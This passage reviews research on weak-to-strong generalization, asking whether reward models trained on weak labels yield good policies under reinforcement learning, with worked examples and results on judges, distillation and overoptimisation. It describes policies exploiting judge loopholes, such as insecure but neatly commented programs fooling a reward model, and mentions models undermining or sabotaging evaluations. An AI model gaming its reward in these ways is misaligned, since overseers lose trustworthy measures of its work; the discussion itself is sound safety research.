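The researchers tested the effect of bad advice without any training. They took critiques that had led the strong model to change a right answer to a wrong one and reused them on its other answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the model got at least one right answer in four attempts on 68.2% of questions with these critiques, compared with 74.8% with no critique and 77.3% with ordinary critiques.

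Training on the filtered critiques raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 61.6% to 68.7%. In a separate experiment on science questions, a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell back to 39.3%. The fall resembles overoptimisation but may be noise, because it amounts to about four of the test's 121 questions and the peak is the best of ten measurements after training began. Jin and colleagues did not measure copied or exploited errors, and their filter depended on knowing which revised answers were correct.

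### Two ways to learn from the same teacher

The clearest comparison comes from Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*. They trained the same student with the same weak teacher in two ways, which differed only in how they used the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The student generated the outputs in both.

Ordinary on-policy distillation trains the student π to match the teacher π_T on text that the student writes. It minimises KL(π‖π_T), which is the same as maximising

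average under π of (log π_T(y) − log π(y))

Training a student to match its teacher's probabilities can be read as reinforcement learning. The student is rewarded for outputs that the teacher makes probable, with a bonus for staying varied. But it maximizes the total only when its probabilities equal the teacher's, so the best policy is a copy of the teacher. A 7-billion-parameter student started at 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, above its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's 51.3%, and fell to about 50% after this training.

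The teacher had learned to solve maths problems through reinforcement learning with correct answers. Feng and colleagues' own method compares it with the same small model before that training, π_ref, and rewards the student for whatever the training had made more likely:

reward = log π_T(y) − log π_ref(y)

If the small model's training followed the usual objective, this difference equals the original reward, apart from its scale and a constant for each prompt. The student's best policy is then

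π*(y) = π₀(y) × (π_T(y)/π_ref(y))^(1/α) / Z

where π₀ is the student before training and α is the weight of its own KL penalty. With α at 1, an output that the small model's training had made twice as likely becomes twice as likely relative to one that it had left alone. The student keeps what it already knew and adopts only the change. Its AIME score rose from 56.7% to 63.1%, and a 4-billion-parameter student that started at 72.5% reached 77.6%.

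This reward also gives the student something to exploit. Suppose training raised an output's probability in the small model from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The formula makes that output 100 times more likely in the student, although the small model would hardly ever write it even after training. A ratio between two tiny probabilities may mean very little. If the penalty is too weak, the student can drift toward outputs like this.

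Feng and colleagues compared the reward with accuracy and found that a higher reward didn't reliably mean a better student. A smaller student trained on responses of up to 6,000 tokens moved further in the direction of the teacher's change than one trained on responses of up to 2,000, but it scored lower on the AIME problems (45.6% against 48.8%). Feng and colleagues suspect that the small models' probabilities became unreliable late in long responses. They didn't count copied or exploited errors, but comparing reward with accuracy could reveal exploitation.

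### What predicts the failure

The table compares these methods with the two standard cases. The fifth column shows whether the student can improve its training score with outputs other than those the supervisor gave or would probably give.

| Training method | Who writes the outputs | What the weak model or person supplies | Refreshed during training? | Can other outputs score better? | What researchers measured |
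|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on weak labels | Supervisor (the labels) | An answer | No | No | Copied errors |
| Reinforcement learning with a weak judge | Student | A score | Yes | Yes | Exploited errors |
| Reinforcement learning to match a teacher's answer | Student | An answer | Yes | No | Accuracy in the main results |
| Offline preference training | Other models or people, before training | A choice between two responses | No | Yes, indirectly | Overoptimisation |
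| Fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning | Teacher | A full solution | No | No | Accuracy, plus an example of a corrected error |
| Imitating selected paths of a weak agent | Weak agent | Attempts, scored by the environment | No | No | Neither kind of error |
| Preference training on a weak agent's attempts | Weak agent | Attempts, scored by the environment | No | Yes, indirectly | Neither kind of error |
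| Critique distillation | Student | A critique | Yes | No | Neither kind of error |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Word probabilities to match | Yes | No | Accuracy, which fell |
| Direct on-policy distillation | Student | The change in word probabilities | Yes | Yes | Reward against accuracy |

Reinforcement learning appears on both sides of the fifth column, as do methods that refresh the student's outputs, so neither feature by itself separates copying from exploitation. A student trained toward the supervisor's own answer does best by agreeing with it, even if the student is free to produce any output. If the target is instead a score that also covers outputs the supervisor would never have produced, the student can move toward the ones the score overrates.

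Offline preference training is harder to classify as supervised or reinforcement learning. The model doesn't search for high-scoring outputs, but training can still shift its probabilities toward responses outside the data. This shift may be slower or more erratic than a search, but no experiment here compares the two under the same weak supervisor.

Supervised fine-tuning can also become a search if developers repeat it on outputs that the supervisor selects. Suppose the judge again scores persuasive wrong answers above correct ones, and the policy again starts with 50% correct answers and 5% persuasive wrong ones. Developers sample eight answers to each problem and fine-tune the policy to imitate the one the judge scores highest. If the policy learns to reproduce the selected answers in the same proportions, its accuracy rises to 66% after one round. After a second round, it falls to 4%,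 because the judge has now picked a persuasive wrong answer almost every time. Each round uses only the ordinary supervised loss, but the judge selects the training examples from the policy's own answers.

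## What do classification results tell us about reinforcement learning?

Classification results show how accurate a reward model is before anyone trains a policy against it. This matters for reinforcement learning because a strong model that has corrected most of its supervisor's mistakes should be harder to exploit than the supervisor. But training a policy changes the outputs that the reward model scores, and accuracy on a fixed test is weak evidence of how well it will score the rare outputs that training finds. In a study from October 2026, policies trained against the more accurate of two kinds of judge were usually worse.

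### From weak labels to a trained policy

Burns and colleagues trained reward models but left the reinforcement-learning step to future work. One of their open questions is whether developers could train a policy against a reward model with a high PGR.

They hope that weak supervisors will eventually help developers build superhuman reward models, which could then be used to align superhuman models. For example, code security is one of the abilities they would like to draw out of a strong model. People would first label programs as secure or insecure, making some mistakes, and developers would fine-tune a strong model on the labels. Developers would then train a policy to write programs that this model rates as secure.

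Suppose the people tend to miss vulnerabilities in long, neatly commented programs. The reward model may copy that mistake, and the policy may then exploit it by learning to write long, neatly commented programs that are insecure. PGR covers only the first stage, in which the reward model copies the mistake.

Some uses of the strong model don't involve training a policy against its answers. Burns and colleagues suggest, for example, using it as an oracle that people question by hand, and for that use, accuracy on similar questions is the right thing to measure. Their wider alignment plan, however, assumes either that a small amount of optimisation will be enough or that researchers can make the reward model robust to more. They say researchers still need to test assumptions like this one.

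They expect ordinary RLHF to work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improve it, partly because their reward models had a PGR of only about 0.1. This is plausible, since a reward model hardly better than its supervisor offers little protection against the supervisor's mistakes. But the inference assumes that accuracy predicts how well training will go. In the earlier worked example, a judge that was right 80% of the time trained a much better policy than one that was right 95% of the time.

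### Why a better classifier might be harder to exploit

If the weak supervisor provides the reward itself, the policy can exploit any supervisor mistake it finds. The two-stage route puts a strong reward model between the supervisor and the policy. This reward model can start from the same pretrained model as the policy, so it should be able to follow most of what the policy writes. For example, it could check the steps of a proof that a less capable judge can't follow and would have to rate by how convincing it sounds.

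Experiments with fixed judges partly support this. Across Wang's 12 pairs, policies tended to fool the better judges less, and Google DeepMind's policy exploited a weakened judge faster than it exploited the standard judge. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) similarly concludes from Gao and colleagues' work that larger reward models and more training data reduce overoptimisation but do not eliminate it.

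The reward model may not stay as capable as the policy, however, because reinforcement learning keeps improving the policy while the reward model stays fixed. Developers could build a new reward model from the improved policy, but they would then need weak labels for the policy's new outputs, which people would find harder to judge than the old ones.

### Which mistakes survive the first stage

Strong students tend to copy patterned mistakes, which are also the easiest for policies to exploit. The first stage may therefore remove mainly the scattered mistakes, which matter least in the second stage.

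Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 20% of a test. Three-quarters of its mistakes are scattered, and the rest come from always accepting fluent solutions with a wrong sum. A student that corrects the scattered mistakes and copies the others scores 95%. If the strong ceiling is 100%, the PGR is 0.75. But a policy that learns to write such solutions would fool the student as easily as it would the supervisor.

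The situation may be better than this. The largest students in the original experiments copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and some of the mistakes they corrected may have followed patterns. PGR can't show which kinds of mistakes they corrected.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers correctly are both 100% accurate, even if one gives right answers 0.9 and wrong answers 0.1 while the other gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Under the formula for the best policy, with a β of 0.1, a policy that starts out right half the time ends up right over 99.9% of the time with the first model's scores but only 55% of the time with the second's. Developers can fix this by rescaling the scores if every gap is too narrow by the same factor, but not if the reward model separates answers widely in one subject and hardly at all in another.

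### Two reward models that change places

A small example shows how optimisation can reverse the ranking of two reward models. Suppose half of the starting policy's responses are right. One reward model, the scattered model, gives a reward of 0.9 to 95% of the right responses and 5% of the wrong ones, and 0.1 to the rest. Its mistakes have nothing in common. It ranks a right response above a wrong one 95% of the time, counting ties as half.

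The other, the loophole model, gives 0.9 to every right response and 0.1 to 99% of wrong ones. The remaining 1%, all of one kind, get 1.0. The loophole model's accuracy on the same comparisons is 99%.

Now suppose the policy writes n responses to each problem and developers keep the one with the highest score. With the loophole model, the chosen response is right if at least one response is right and none uses the loophole. The probability of this is 0.995ⁿ − 0.495ⁿ.

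| Responses to choose from (n) | KL divergence | Right answers, scattered model | Right answers, loophole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 89% | 92% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 95% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 95% | 1% |

The loophole model does better at first, peaking at about 96% when n is 7, but the scattered model does better from n = 11 onward. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. With a β of 0.01, the best policy is right 95% of the time under the scattered model and less than 1% under the loophole model.

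The loophole model would do better on a classification test. In 1,000 comparisons, it would make about 10 mistakes, and the scattered model would make about 50. If the loophole were a thousand times rarer, the test would have only about a 1% chance of including an example of it.

The example favors the scattered model, because none of its mistakes scores higher than a right answer. A real reward model gives a continuous range of scores, so some scattered mistakes would score higher than right answers. But the policy would have to find each of these mistakes separately, because learning one wouldn't help it find the next.

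### More accurate judges, worse policies

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used creative writing to test whether accurate judges train good policies. They first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It was right on 79% of new pairs. They called this model Gold, treated its choices as correct, and trained smaller judges (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) to reproduce them.

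The answer-only judges gave a verdict immediately and were trained with supervised fine-tuning. The thinking judges reasoned first and were trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching Gold's verdict. At every size, the thinking judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories.

Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies with up to 8 billion parameters. A policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge chose one, and DPO trained the policy to favor that choice. The policy then wrote new stories, so the judge had to assess the kind of writing its earlier choices had encouraged. Raychev and colleagues computed Elo ratings from Gold's comparisons of stories from different policies and stages of training.

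They compared the two kinds of judge in eight combinations of policy size and judge size. In seven of the eight, the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating. Its average lead across all eight was 126 points, so Gold would pick its policy's story about two-thirds of the time. In five combinations, the 95% interval for the lead was entirely above zero. Policies trained by thinking judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for policies trained by answer-only judges.

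Another experiment compared versions of a single thinking judge saved during its training. The judge's accuracy on the fixed stories rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, but the version that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than the final version did.

Larger judges helped. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1,488 with an answer-only judge of the same size, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter one and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The pattern was less regular for thinking judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

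These results give some support to the two-stage route, but less to using PGR to guide it. The route's main advantage is that the reward model can be large, and larger judges trained better policies. But developers who chose between the two kinds of judge by their accuracy on a fixed test would usually have picked the worse one.

Larger policies also seemed to peak earlier. Under a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training (about 460 steps), the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though the ratings aren't enough to confirm the cause. Earlier experiments had found no consistent effect of policy size.

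The main result warrants caution. The two kinds of judge differed in how they learned as well as in whether they reasoned, so reasoning may not be the cause. Gold was an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may favor the same kinds of stories as the answer-only judges. When a different, much larger model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from the answer-only judge's policy 42 times, which is close to even. In one combination, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy began with the same line, so Gold may have scored some of these stories too high as well.

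The judges also learned from labels that were correct by definition, so the study leaves out the weak supervisor's mistakes. Its general point, that accuracy on a fixed test can be a poor predictor of training results, is not new. Raychev and colleagues cite earlier papers as having shown it, including one by Frick and colleagues from 2024.

### Reward models on unfamiliar responses

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, from May 2026, does include weak supervisors. It tests how well a reward model trained on one set of human or AI preferences predicts another. This matters for reinforcement learning because a policy in training also produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from.

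The study ran the standard weak-to-strong experiment on three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. Llama 3.2 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B supervised Qwen3 8B. The table shows the accuracy of Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer3, one of the helpfulness datasets. The bottom row instead shows the accuracy of strong models trained on correct labels from each column's dataset.

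| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| Strong student, plain fine-tuning | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| Strong ceiling, correct HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
| Strong model, correct labels from the tested dataset | 79.3% | 77.3% | 72.6% |

The student beat its supervisor on HelpSteer3 but was barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. The ceiling also did badly there, so wrong labels explain only part of the drop.

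Across all the unfamiliar datasets, students trained with plain fine-tuning scored 6.4 points below strong models trained on correct labels from the tested dataset. When the students' training labels were correct, the gap was still 5.2 points, so the weak labels accounted for only 1.2. PGR on a familiar test measures the effect of weak labels, which was much smaller than the effect of changing datasets.

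Students still outperformed their supervisors on unfamiliar data. Their average lead, calculated from the study's published accuracies, was 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 points on familiar data. Students were more accurate in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar data, although some of the leads were small. This suggests that a weak-to-strong reward model would often judge new responses better than its supervisor, even if both were less reliable than on familiar ones.

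The study also proposes a remedy called anchoring, which penalises the student when its internal activity drifts too far from that of the original pretrained model. Anchoring reduced the extra drop in performance from weak labels on unfamiliar data from 1.2 points to 0.2, but most of the gap caused by the change of dataset remained.

A new dataset is still an imperfect stand-in for a trained policy. Some of the apparent errors may be differences of opinion, because people and AI systems created the preference labels under different rules. On the other hand, a policy is trained to write responses that score well with the reward model, and the new responses were not written for that purpose, so a policy could cause a much larger drop in accuracy.

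### Would the confidence loss help?

The confidence loss trains a student partly on its own current answer. In the second stage, its effect depends on how developers turn the student's output into a reward. Suppose a yes-or-no supervisor gives a right solution a 0.7 probability of being correct and a persuasive wrong one 0.8, and the student also classifies both as correct. With an α of 0.75, the blended labels are 0.925 and 0.95. If the student learns those labels exactly and its probability is the reward, the wrong solution's reward advantage shrinks from 0.1 to 0.025. With a β of 0.05, training then multiplies the odds of the wrong solution over the right one by about 1.6 instead of 7.4.

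The opposite happens with a reward model that compares two responses. Suppose the supervisor gives the persuasive wrong response a 60% chance of being better than the right one, and the student agrees. The blended label is then 0.9. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the wrong response's lead rises from about 0.4 points to 2.2, so the policy has a much stronger incentive to produce it. The confidence loss also strengthens correct preferences, so it helps only if the student is usually right about the responses that compete for the top score.

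No experiment seems to have tested this with a trained policy. The nearest evidence comes from *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, which tested how often Llama reward models picked the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows the results.

| Reward model trained on | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 45.2% | 47.1% | 48.9% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 44.2% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
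| UltraFeedback | 53.6% | 52.8% | 55.5% |

The confidence loss helped in one case, made almost no difference in another and slightly hurt performance in the third. Anchoring did best in all three.

Among reward models trained on the same dataset, those with higher accuracy on pairs also picked the best of four responses more often. This was not always true across datasets. With plain fine-tuning, the model trained on Anthropic Helpful was slightly more accurate on pairs than the one trained on HelpSteer3 (70.3% against 69.6%) but slightly worse at picking the best of four.

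Choosing from four responses is also very mild optimisation. If all four came from one policy, the KL divergence from that policy would be only about 0.6. In the loophole example, the more dangerous reward model still looked better at that level of optimisation.

### Knowledge the student has already seen

Another reason to doubt that the classification results will carry over is pretraining leakage, which occurs when the student has already seen similar work during pretraining. For example, the science questions in one of the founding paper's datasets resemble questions that were very likely in GPT-4's training text. Training on the weak labels may only need to bring out what the student already learned from such text.

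Burns and colleagues warn that this could make their results too optimistic, since a superhuman model may have developed its abilities through reinforcement learning rather than from examples in text.

The problem could be worse in the second stage. When a policy starts to write programs or proofs unlike anything in the pretraining text, the reward model has to judge them without having seen good and bad examples of such work. It may recognise familiar mistakes reliably but still miss a new one. A classification test made from ordinary human questions would not reveal this weakness.

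Leakage can't explain all of the students' improvement over their weak supervisors, because students also improved in the founding paper's image experiment, which avoids much of the leakage. A second student in that experiment had a PGR of 0.58. But the experiment was also a classification task on a fixed set of images, with no policy searching for images that the student would misclassify.

### What researchers have proposed

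Researchers on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI safety research, have disagreed about what weak-to-strong training is for. *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* (2025) points out that, given its original motivation, it is a model of the problem of how people could supervise superhuman systems. But researchers often describe it as one method for solving that problem. If it is a model of the problem, classification is only one way to study it, and researchers could use the same weak supervisors and strong students to study reinforcement learning.

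In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh, with help from Buck, Ryan and Fabien, describes two ways to deal with a weak supervisor. Scalable oversight makes the supervisor stronger, for example by having a model criticise its own answers. Weak-to-strong methods leave the supervisor weak and try to make the student generalise correctly from its supervision. Ansh thinks researchers should treat these as a single field and combine them freely.

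For the first stage, Ansh suggests that a person compare two responses after reading the model's critiques of both, and say how confident they are. Developers would then train a reward model only on the confident choices, or on all of them with a confidence loss. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, an essay by one of the founding paper's authors, also treats the two approaches as complementary and says that either could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly.

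Ansh would also test both approaches the same way. Researchers would hide the correct answers for some task, use any method to get the best performance they could, and then grade the result. If they did this with a policy trained against a weak-to-strong reward model, the grade would reflect both the reward model's training and the policy's. A high PGR for the reward model would not improve the grade if the policy learned to exploit that model.

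This test assumes that the models aren't trying to undermine it. Burns and colleagues make a similar assumption about pretrained models, and the assumption matters here because the reward model is a strong model that people can't fully check. Ansh proposes a separate test in which one team secretly trains a model to sabotage another team's method, but doubts it would be fair to many weak-to-strong methods.

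Ansh also suggests avoiding weak labels where possible. Developers could train models on difficult subjects that people can evaluate well, perhaps the design of secure cryptography, and hope that the training carries over to AI safety research. Ansh suspects this would be easier than going from easy problems to hard ones. The preference-shift results are a mild reason for caution, since changing datasets reduced accuracy more than weak labels did. But those results may apply less to subjects like cryptography, because people disagree far more about which chat response is more helpful than about whether someone has broken a code.

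### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment that trains a strong reward model on a weaker supervisor's labels and then trains a policy against it by reinforcement learning. One may exist, because the literature is large and similar methods go by many names. The closest studies each leave out part of this procedure.

*Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) trains a small model on preferences and uses the resulting change in its word probabilities as a reward for a larger model, much as direct on-policy distillation does. This reward trains the larger model directly, without a strong reward model in between. Gao and colleagues trained policies against much smaller reward models, but their labels were correct by definition. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* uses both weak labels and strong reward models, but it studies only the choice among four responses and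 leaves policy training to future work.

Researchers could run the experiment on maths problems with known answers, training copies of the same policy against three judges: the weak supervisor, a strong student trained on the supervisor's labels, and a strong ceiling model trained on correct labels. Accuracy on new problems would show how much of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling carries over to reinforcement learning, and how long the policies train before they start exploiting their judges. Researchers could also use several students with different PGRs and check whether those with the highest PGR produce the best policies.
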